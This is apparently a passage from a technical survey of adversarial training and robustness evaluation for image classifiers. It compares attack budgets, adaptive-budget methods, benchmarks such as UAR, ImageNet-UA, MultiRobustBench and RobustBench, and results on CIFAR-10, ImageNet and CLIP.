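| PGD, fixed at 24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| PGD, raised gradually to 24 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA, limit 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% | 11.5% |
| MMA, limit 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% |
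| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% |

With a limit of 32, MMA nearly matches the clean accuracy of PGD training at a budget of 8 and is 6.6 points more accurate at a test budget of 16. It is also much less sensitive to a badly chosen limit, since a fixed budget of 24 ruins PGD training. But TRADES is more accurate than MMA at test budgets of 4, 8 and 12, and is within a point of it at 16. So adapting ε to each image is not the only way to balance clean and robust accuracy, and this comparison does not show that it is the best. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network from its inventors, so other differences in training may also affect the results.

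*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) used a simpler rule. The program stores a budget for every training image and tries a slightly larger one in each epoch. The stored budget rises if the network still classifies the attacked image correctly at the larger budget, and falls if the network fails even at the current one. Training begins with about ten epochs at a fixed budget, because an untrained network misclassifies nearly every image and would push all the budgets towards zero.

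On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its accuracy on 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%. Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and none gave as good a combination of clean and robust accuracy.

The results on ImageNet are more mixed. The attacks there were targeted, so they had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-152.

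| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16/255 | 57.3% | 56.8% | 54.8% | 49.9% | 40.4% |
| Separate budget for each image | 67.4% | 66.0% | 59.3% | 45.0% | 27.9% |

Separate budgets raise accuracy by 10 points on clean images but lower it by nearly 13 at 16/255, and they stop being the better choice somewhere between 8/255 and 12/255. One would expect this if the rule gives many images budgets below 16/255. The CIFAR-10 budgets also made sense to people. Images with small budgets were often ambiguous, and an attack at 16/255 could make them look like another class.

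### Training above the test budget

Another option is to train at a larger budget than an attacker is expected to use. The table shows the results for N-FGSM and GradAlign, two one-step methods that resist catastrophic overfitting, against 50-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training budget | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, PGD | GradAlign, clean | GradAlign, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 80.6% | 48.1% | 81.9% | 48.1% |
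| 12/255 | 71.5% | 50.2% | 73.3% | 50.6% |
| 16/255 | 63.2% | 46.5% | 61.3% | 46.7% |

Training at 12/255 raises robust accuracy by about 2 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 9 points. At 16/255, the gain in robust accuracy also disappears. Training at these larger budgets does not work for FGSM with only a random start, which collapses.

Networks trained on iterated attacks gain even less. In the *Supplementary Material* of Addepalli and colleagues' paper, PGD training at 8/255, 10/255 and 16/255 gave 48.6%, 48.7% and 46.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with clean accuracies of 81.1%, 79.4% and 64.9%. The network trained at 16/255 kept 71% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 60% for the network trained at 8/255, but its robust accuracy was still lower because it had far fewer correct answers to begin with.

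The budget can also be too large for training to work at all. When Ding and colleagues trained at a fixed budget of 24/255, accuracy was about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Their theory suggests that this happens because almost every margin starts near zero, and training at a budget far above the margins need not increase them. Training succeeded when they raised the budget gradually from zero over 50 epochs, much as gradual increases had made training work for MNIST networks at 0.4. Compared with the network trained at a fixed 16/255, the resulting network was only one point more accurate at a test budget of 16/255 and was 5 points less accurate at 8/255.

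### A network that is told the budget

Hou and Liu argue that one set of weights has to compromise because different budgets call for different features. Their Threat Conditional Network (TCN) therefore takes ε as a second input alongside the image. It converts ε into sines and cosines at random frequencies, and a small network turns these into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's layers:

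$$\big(1 + \Gamma(\varepsilon)\big) \odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

Here F(x) is a layer's output, Γ and B set the scale and shift, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The adjustments are small. In the first layer, the average scale falls from 1.03 at ε = 0 to just under 1.00 at 8/255. The extra parts add 4.6% to the number of parameters and almost nothing to the computation.

During training, each attack's budget is drawn at random and given to the network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, three-sevenths of the draws were zero and one-seventh went to each of the other four budgets. The table shows accuracy under PGD when the network is given the true test budget and when it is always given the same value.

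| Value given to the network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True test budget | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Always 8/255 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |
| Always 1/255 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Always 0 | 93.9% | 86.6% | 74.5% | 44.9% | 11.7% |

The network in the first row matches or beats the best specialised network at every budget except zero, but this assumes that someone tells it the attack's strength, which a real attacker has no reason to reveal. If the defender sets the assumed strength to 0 to get the best clean accuracy, accuracy under an attack at 8/255 is only 11.7%.

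The safe choice is to fix the network's ε input at 8/255. This lowers accuracy on clean images by 6.4 points, but it lowers average accuracy on attacked images by only 0.3 points and raises accuracy at 4/255. Most of the benefit of knowing the budget therefore comes from knowing which images are clean, which amounts to having a perfect attack detector. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs ε as an input and leave estimating it to future work.

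The results are also weaker under AutoAttack. The next table compares TCN, again given the true budget, with ordinary PGD-trained networks that aren't given it.

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TCN | 93.9% | 84.3% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18, trained at 4/255 | 88.5% | 80.6% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% | 65.2% |
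| ResNet-18, trained at 8/255 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% | 63.0% |
| Wide, TCN | 94.6% | 86.4% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 24.5% | 66.8% |
| Wide, trained at 4/255 | 90.9% | 85.0% | 79.1% | 63.1% | 31.5% | 69.9% |
| Wide, trained at 8/255 | 86.4% | 80.9% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 37.5% | 68.2% |

These figures, from Hou and Liu's appendix, contradict their claim that TCN matches or surpasses the best ordinary network at every budget and under every attack they tried. At 8/255, TCN is 6 points behind the best ordinary network with ResNet-18 and 13 points behind with the wide network. With the wide network, ordinary training at 4/255 has a higher average than TCN, even though TCN is given the budget and the ordinary network is not. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack at 8/255 lowers the wide TCN's accuracy by 22 points but the ordinary wide network's by only 8, so PGD fails to find many more of TCN's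 adversarial examples.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the wide TCN is already less accurate under PGD than networks trained at the test budget. It scores 21.8% compared with 39.6% at 8/255, and 42.0% compared with 47.6% at 4/255. With ResNet-18, the gap at 8/255 is under 3 points.

### Budgets that change what a person sees

At 8/255, the changes to a CIFAR-10 image are hard to see, and the original label is still correct. At 16/255, this is not always true. Some perturbations still look like faint noise, but Addepalli and colleagues show others that make a frog look partly like a deer. At 32/255, a person would give many attacked images a different label.

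The standard training objective requires the original label for every image in the box. At 16/255, it therefore trains the network to label some deer-like images as frogs, which conflicts with what it learns from real deer. The table shows how three training methods performed at the larger budget on CIFAR-10. AWP extends TRADES by also perturbing the network's weights during training, and GAMA is a strong 100-step gradient attack.

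| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |

PGD training at 16/255 improves robustness at that budget but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. TRADES and AWP do worse at 16/255 with training at 16/255 than with training at 8/255, so matching the training and test budgets is not always best. The way they generate attacks may contribute. TRADES maximises the difference between the clean and attacked outputs, which Addepalli and colleagues say produces a weaker attack than maximising the classification loss.

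The network under attack also affects whether a perturbation changes what a person sees. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to look like noise even at 16/255, whereas gradient attacks on robust networks tend to look like another class. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One input equals the true label 90% of the time and represents what a person would notice. Many other inputs are mostly noise, but each is weakly correlated with the true label.

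Suppose there are 900 weak inputs, each with an average of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each one by 0.2 away from the label reverses the average and reduces accuracy to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 90% of the time, and changes of 0.2 don't affect it. To fool it, the attacker has to change the strong input, which a person would notice.

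A white-box test of a robust network at 16/255 can therefore count an answer as wrong even though a person would agree with it. So Addepalli and colleagues judge robustness at 16/255 mainly by Square Attack and RayS, which use no gradients and tend to leave the image looking like its original class.

Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), raises the budget gradually to 16/255. Up to 12/255, it trains much like AWP. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of attack. The first raises the loss while keeping the image close to the original by a learned measure of visual similarity, and the network is trained to give the same output as on the clean image. The second is an ordinary attack that may change what the picture shows. Its training target is a weighted average of the network's outputs for the clean image and for a version attacked at 24/255, with at least 80%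 of the weight on the clean image's output.

The resulting ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 80.2%, about the same as AWP trained at 8/255. Its accuracy was 50.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 49.9% for AWP, and 29.6% under Square Attack and RayS combined at 16/255, compared with 27.2%. The gains were larger on a wide network, which reached 58.0% compared with 56.2% under AutoAttack and 35.3% compared with 30.9% under the combined attacks.

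Much of the improvement in clean accuracy comes from increasing the budget gradually. Clean accuracy was 71.6% with a fixed budget of 16/255 and neither of the special attacks. Raising the budget gradually brought it to 77.2%. Adding the special attacks raised it by another 3 points but lowered accuracy against GAMA at 16/255 from 24.9% to 22.7%. That loss matters less if a person would label some of GAMA's images differently, but Addepalli's group did not ask people to label the test images.

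Addepalli and colleagues also found that low-contrast images can look like another class to a person at fairly small budgets, while high-contrast images keep their appearance at much larger ones. When they divided the test images into ten groups by contrast, OA-AT's advantage over AWP was greatest on the high-contrast groups. On SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers with many low-contrast images, they treated only changes of up to 4/255 as imperceptible.

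### Transfer attacks at larger budgets

As the test budget grows, accuracy falls faster under some attacks than others. The table gives results from Addepalli and colleagues for a CIFAR-10 network that was trained on PGD at 8/255 and has a clean accuracy of 81.1%.

| Attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, built on another network | 78.9% | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| FGSM with a random start, white-box | 63.5% | 54.4% | 46.3% |
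| GAMA, white-box | 49.0% | 30.8% | 15.8% |

Doubling the budget lowers the network's accuracy by less than 5 points on the transferred FGSM examples but by 33 points under GAMA. An evaluator who ran only transfer attacks would conclude that the training budget hardly matters. The gap between white-box FGSM and GAMA also grows, from 14 points at 8/255 to 31 at 16/255, because a single gradient becomes less reliable as the step gets longer.

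Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found similar resistance on ImageNet in *RobustBlack*, which tested 13 black-box attacks, including several iterated versions of FGSM designed to transfer well. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of images, while MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the iterated attack, succeeded on 1.7%. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 2.9%, although it fooled an undefended ResNet-50 about 90% of the time.

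Larger budgets raised the success rates, but only TREMBA, which combines other networks with repeated queries to the target, passed 30% against the robust network, and it needed an extremely large budget. Running the attacks for longer made little difference. With five times as many steps, the success rate of MI-FGSM against the robust network rose from 10.5% to 12.7%.

The difference comes from the direction of the perturbation. If the substitute network had ordinary training, a transfer attack exploits weak patterns that have little effect on a robust target, and a larger budget only moves the image further in that ineffective direction. A white-box attack follows the target's gradient, so it can use the extra budget for changes that do affect the target.

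Djilani and colleagues found support for this when they built the attacks on robust substitutes instead. BASES, an attack that combines several substitutes, then succeeded 12.6% of the time against one of the strongest defended networks, up from 1.3%. Robust substitutes made attacks on an undefended network much less effective. Transfer attacks at a large budget may therefore fail only because the attacker chose the wrong substitute.

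### Robust versions of CLIP

Researchers now run similar tests on CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text. It can classify images from new data sets by comparing them with written class names, which is called zero-shot classification. Developers make it more robust by fine-tuning its image encoder on attacked images. According to *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), earlier studies mostly fine-tuned at a budget of only 1/255. That paper also fine-tunes at 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, but it tests each of those models at its own training budget, so the comparison does not show how a model trained at one budget performs at another.

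Accuracy at larger test budgets is low. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports the accuracy of four fine-tuning methods under 100-step PGD at 4/255, averaged over 15 zero-shot data sets. Accuracy ranges from 2.3% for TeCoA, an early method, to 8.7% for the paper's own method. TGA-ZSR, which uses the text to guide the network's attention, scores 7.1%.

Even these figures may be too high. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested several of the same methods with AutoAttack at 2/255 on 14 data sets, and TeCoA averaged 16.6% accuracy and TGA-ZSR 0.02%. The averages are not directly comparable, because the two papers used different collections of data sets and may have trained the models differently. But a method with almost no accuracy at 2/255 should not have 7% at 4/255, and the most likely explanation is that PGD missed most of that method's adversarial examples.

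Robust CLIP encoders can also replace the standard one in systems such as LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with the original encoder fails almost completely at 8/255. The paper's fine-tuning method does best on average at that budget, but its average accuracy on questions about images is only 0.6 points higher than TeCoA's.

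## Networks trained on one perturbation type and tested on many

Early tests of how far robustness transfers between perturbation types used one budget per type and small images. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) compared five types at six or seven budgets each, on full-sized photographs.

They kept every tenth class of ImageNet, 100 in all, and trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, separately on each perturbation type at a range of budgets. They then tested the trained networks against all 32 combinations of type and budget. Three of the types limit the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of the change to the picture. The JPEG attack changes the numbers that JPEG compression uses to describe small blocks of a picture, and its budget limits the largest change to any of them. The elastic attack warps the picture by giving each pixel the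 colour of a nearby point. Its budget limits how many pixels away that point can be, and a smoothing step makes neighbouring pixels shift together.

| Type | Smallest budget | Largest budget | Number of budgets | Steps in training | Steps in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 32 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
| ℓ2 | 150 | 4,800 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
| ℓ1 | 9,562.5 | 612,000 | 7 | 10 | 50 |
| JPEG | 0.03125 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
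| Elastic | 0.25 | 16 | 7 | 30 | 100 |

Each budget is double the one before it, and the norm budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale. Each attack targeted one class chosen at random from the 99 wrong ones. Kang and colleagues trained only on attacked images, drawing ε at random between zero and the network's maximum. They ran more attack steps in testing than in training to make sure the attacks had converged. Even so, they were not confident that 100 steps found the best elastic attacks, so accuracies against that type may be too high.

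For the ℓ1 attack, Kang and colleagues switched to the Frank-Wolfe algorithm because it avoids projection, which is complicated when both an ℓ1 limit and the valid pixel range apply. At each step, the algorithm pushes the pixel values with the largest gradients to the end of their range until the budget runs out, then moves the current image part of the way towards the result.

### Choosing comparable budgets

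Budgets for different perturbation types can't be compared numerically, so Kang and colleagues chose each range by how the attack affected networks trained against it. At the smallest budget, such a network should be about as accurate as an ordinary network is on clean images. At the largest, the attack should either reduce accuracy substantially despite the training or change the images enough to confuse people.

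Their follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), made the rule exact. The smallest budget is the largest one that leaves a trained network within 3 percentage points of 87%, the accuracy of an ordinary network on clean images. The largest budget is the smallest one that reduces accuracy below 25% or confuses people. They picked six budgets from that range whose effects best matched those of the six ℓ∞ budgets.

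The follow-up also added fog, snow and Gabor attacks. The attacker adjusts the pattern of simulated fog in the first and the brightness and direction of simulated snowflakes in the second. Gabor covers the picture with striped noise. The table gives the best accuracy of any network trained on the same type of attack at each of the six budgets.

| Attack | Smallest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Largest | Average |
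|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% | 60.5% |
| ℓ1 | 84.4% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.9% | 56.4% | 36.1% | 67.5% |
| Gabor | 84.0% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 66.2% | 44.7% | 14.6% | 61.5% |
| Fog | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 74.9% |

Over all six budgets, ℓ∞ is the stronger attack by 7 points. But if an evaluator tested only the three smallest ℓ∞ budgets and the three largest ℓ1 budgets, the averages would be 81.0% and 53.8%, and ℓ1 would look much stronger.

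Kang and colleagues deliberately made this mistake in their first paper by dropping the small budgets for ℓ1, JPEG and elastic attacks and the large ones for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. In the resulting grid, ℓ1 looked stronger than ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG, and training on any other type seemed to give almost no protection against elastic attacks. The full grid contradicts both impressions and shows that training on other types does help against weak elastic attacks. Testing only small budgets can cause the opposite error of overstating robustness. In the follow-up, a network trained on ℓ2 attacks looked robust to elastic attacks at small budgets but lost that robustness at large ones.

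Even with a well-chosen range of budgets, doubling the budget may strengthen one attack more than another. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that would hold however the budget scales were stretched.

### Scoring a network against one attack

To summarise a row of such a grid, the follow-up defines a score called UAR:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

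Acc is the network's accuracy against attack A at each of the six budgets, and ATA is the best accuracy from training on that type, as in the table above. For example, if a network's ℓ∞ accuracies are 80%, 75%, 65%, 45%, 15% and 2%, they add up to 282. The ℓ∞ row of the table adds up to 362.8, so the network's UAR is 77.7. Dividing by the ATA values keeps an attack from lowering every network's score just because it is strong.

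mUAR is the mean UAR over six attacks that developers are not supposed to train on: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. Budget matching works well for Gabor but poorly for fog, whose largest budget still leaves a trained network 64.7% accurate. Fog therefore has a sixth of the weight in mUAR even though it never becomes as strong as ℓ∞.

### Elastic training and ℓ2 training

Networks trained on elastic attacks were more accurate against those attacks than against any other type. Raising the elastic training budget to 4 or more generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all four other types. Because the loss appeared across the other attacks, a different choice of test budgets would not make it disappear. The follow-up gives figures for ℓ∞:

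| Elastic training budget | UAR against elastic | UAR against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 37 |
| 4 | 81 | 36 |
| 8 | 91 | 31 |

Elastic training still helps a good deal against ℓ∞, since an undefended network has a UAR of only 7.3 against it. The harm comes from training at larger budgets than those that carry over best. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, report that earlier studies found JPEG training to carry over to unseen attacks better than training on elastic, fog, snow or Gabor attacks.

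Training on ℓ2 attacks carried over to other attack types slightly better than training on ℓ∞ attacks. Kang and colleagues paired networks trained at ℓ2 budgets from 300 to 4,800 with networks trained at ℓ∞ budgets from 1 to 16. The ℓ2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks and more accurate against all other attacks. The next table gives results from the follow-up.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | mUAR |
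|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training at an ℓ2 budget of 1,200 gives about the same ℓ∞ score as training at an ℓ∞ budget of 4. The ℓ2-trained network's mean score on unseen attacks is 4.5 points higher, but its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower. Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 increases the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowers the mean score on unseen attacks by 5. An evaluator who ran only ℓ∞ attacks would choose the network trained at 16, even though it does worse than the one trained at 4 on clean images, ℓ2 attacks and unseen attacks.

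The best mean score here, 50.7, is far below what networks score when trained on the attack used to test them. For each attack, the best network had a UAR above 80.

### The ImageNet-UA score

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the follow-up's set of unseen attacks as a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. It appears in a much later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which keeps the original date but tests networks from as late as 2023. The benchmark uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and eight attacks. Elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor remain from the earlier set, and the other four are new. Wood overlays rings like wood grain, glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bands, kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and pixel makes blocks of the picture coarser. Each attack runs PGD on its own variables, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, instead of on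 the pixels.

The new score, UA2, is simply the average accuracy over the eight attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A)$$

The table shows this for four networks. The first three are ResNet-50s. The fourth, DINOv2, is a much larger network pretrained without labels or adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary | Trained on ℓ∞, 8/255 | Trained on ℓ2, 5 | DINOv2 |
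|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 42.6% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 46.2% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 29.9% |
| **UA2** | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 27.7% |

The ℓ2-trained network averages 13.9% accuracy across the eight attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that ℓ2 training is the stronger baseline, as the 2019 experiments had found. But its whole advantage in this comparison comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the averages are 10.4% for ℓ∞ training and 10.2% for ℓ2 training, and each network is ahead on some attacks. ℓ∞ training also does not always fail against JPEG, since a more modern network, ConvNeXt, scored 39.0% on it after ℓ∞ training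 at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training led by 45.8% to 41.5%, but the lead disappeared (51.2% against 51.5%) when the networks were trained at smaller budgets on a data set of generated images a thousand times larger. The advantage of ℓ2 training is therefore less general than the 2019 grid suggested.

UA2 is easier to compute than mUAR because it needs no reference networks, but it doesn't combine results across the range of budgets that Kang and colleagues argued for. Kaufmann and colleagues define low, medium and high versions of the score and report mainly the medium one. They checked with human raters that medium attacks leave the pictures recognisable. People chose the right label for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. They were least accurate on Glitch, at 80.2%.

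These weaknesses appear only when the attack searches for the worst pattern. With random patterns of the same eight kinds, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and the ℓ2-trained one 43.2%, but under attack the ℓ2-trained one scored higher. A test with random snow or noise could therefore lead a developer to choose the network that is weaker under attack.

Several networks without adversarial training had zero accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but higher UA2 scores than the adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Better pretraining and newer designs seem to help. ConvNeXt-V2 added self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer, and it scored 19.1% at the largest size at which the two versions were matched, compared with 10.6% for the original ConvNeXt.

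DINOv2 had the highest score of all, but that score may be too high. It kept 15.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0.0%, even at 2/255. The same switch lowered the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. All eight attacks in UA2 rely on PGD, so they may also miss many of DINOv2's adversarial examples.

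### Average and worst-case results

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) rank networks by their average result and separately by their worst, because an average can hide a complete failure against one attack. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine perturbation types at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. The types are the three norms, two JPEG attacks, elastic deformation, small shifts of individual pixels, colour changes, and attacks limited by a learned measure of visual similarity.

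Their main measure, the competitiveness ratio, divides a network's accuracy against an attack by the accuracy of a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack. The result is then multiplied by 100. Here is an invented case with three attacks:

| Attack | Specialist's accuracy | Network's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 70% | 63% | 90 |
| ℓ∞ | 50% | 40% | 80 |
| Elastic | 60% | 3% | 5 |

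This network has an average ratio of 58 and a worst-case ratio of 5. Union accuracy is even stricter, because the attacker can pick a different perturbation type for each image.

In the real tests, the best average ratio was 67.76 and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. So even the most reliable network had only about a thirtieth of the specialist's accuracy on some attack. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a better worst-case ratio, at least 10, because it would be right on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images whatever the attack.

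Different networks also lead the two rankings. The top network in the average ranking was trained on all three norms and used extra data. The second, with a score of 65.44, was trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with a million generated images. The top three networks in the worst-case ranking placed fourth to sixth in the average ranking. Their clean accuracy was about 72%, compared with 89% and 92% for the top two in the average ranking.

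Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to resist. The best average ratio any network reached was 38.48 over the elastic attacks and 50.35 over the small pixel shifts. This fits the earlier finding that robustness to elastic attacks is hard to combine with robustness to other types. When Dai and colleagues tracked networks during training on the visual-similarity attack, the average ratio generally rose with more epochs, while the worst-case ratio fell because of elastic attacks. A million generated images raised the average ratio but made little difference to the worst-case ratio.

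Another of their measures, the stability constant, is meant to detect sudden drops like the one just past 0.3 on MNIST. It compares a training attack P₁ with a test attack P₂ of nearly equal strength:

$$\max_{P_1,\,P_2}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

The strength s of an attack is the specialist's error rate, and the two attacks may differ in strength by at most 3 points. If a network is 48% accurate against its training attack and 8% accurate against one that is 2 points stronger, that pair gives a value of 20. A low constant means accuracy changes little between attacks of similar difficulty.

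In practice, the constant is hard to interpret. The leader of the worst-case ranking has a constant of 4,947. Accuracy can change by at most 100 points, so for a value this high, the strengths of two attacks must differ by about 0.02 points or less, or two images in the 10,000-image test set. The constant then depends heavily on how close two specialists' error rates are, which is unrelated to the network under test.

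### Design choices that helped

The studies so far mostly compare training attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead trains only on ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 and varies the network, its pretraining and how it is fine-tuned. It fine-tunes 40 pretrained networks on six small data sets, five of natural photographs and one of satellite images. With two losses (PGD-style adversarial training and TRADES) and three ways of fine-tuning, this makes 1,440 trained configurations.

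The tests use the four attacks of AutoAttack under each of three norms, for 12 attacks, with budgets of 75 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞. They also include clean images and images with 11 kinds of common corruption, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. A configuration's sum score adds its accuracies, each between 0 and 1, on five groups of images (clean, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and corrupted) across six data sets, so the maximum is 30.

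A large ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had the best score, 19.79, which is an average accuracy of 66%. It had ordinary supervised pretraining on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, followed by 50 epochs of training all its weights with the TRADES loss. On two of the six data sets, the best configurations were above 80% accurate in all five groups.

Several choices helped:

- TRADES did better than PGD-style training overall, especially in large networks. It accounted for eight of the nine configurations that came in the top three for their size.
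- Convolutional networks did better than those built only on attention, the mechanism behind transformers. Among small networks, hybrids of the two were strongest, and one with at most 10 million parameters scored 15.83.
- Fine-tuning all the weights for 50 epochs gave a best score 61% higher than 5 epochs did, and 53% higher than training only the final layer.
- Supervised pretraining on large data sets worked best with the full 50 epochs. Adversarial pretraining took the top three places when fine-tuning was short or confined to the last layer, but its best place after full fine-tuning was ninth.

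Larger networks did better in the guide's tests, whereas Dai and colleagues found that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. The guide's networks were pretrained on large data sets, and its tests include no optimised elastic or colour attacks. A large network might do worse on attacks that differ so much from its training attack because it fits that attack closely.

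The guide also measures whether configurations that rank high in one group of images rank high in the others. The average correlation was 0.80 overall, 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. This is encouraging for developers who can run only one test, but part of the correlation arises because a configuration that learned a data set badly does badly in every group. The sum score also includes clean accuracy and accuracy on the training attack, so a high score does not necessarily mean that robustness carried over.

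Small design changes can especially affect robustness to unseen norms. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks on ℓ∞ attacks and replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short series of convolutions. This change and adjustments to the training scheme together improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and improved it even more for unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

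### What RobustBench ranks

Most published comparisons still use one perturbation type and one budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created the *RobustBench* public ranking because faulty evaluations had made many defences look better than they were. Its best-known list covers CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. In April 2026, that list had 98 defended models and one ordinary network, which scored 0.0%.

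| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same kind of network with an added filtering step | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 6 | Two networks combined | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.66%. The top CIFAR-10 entry scored nearly 30 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network, so training for this one attack has improved a great deal.

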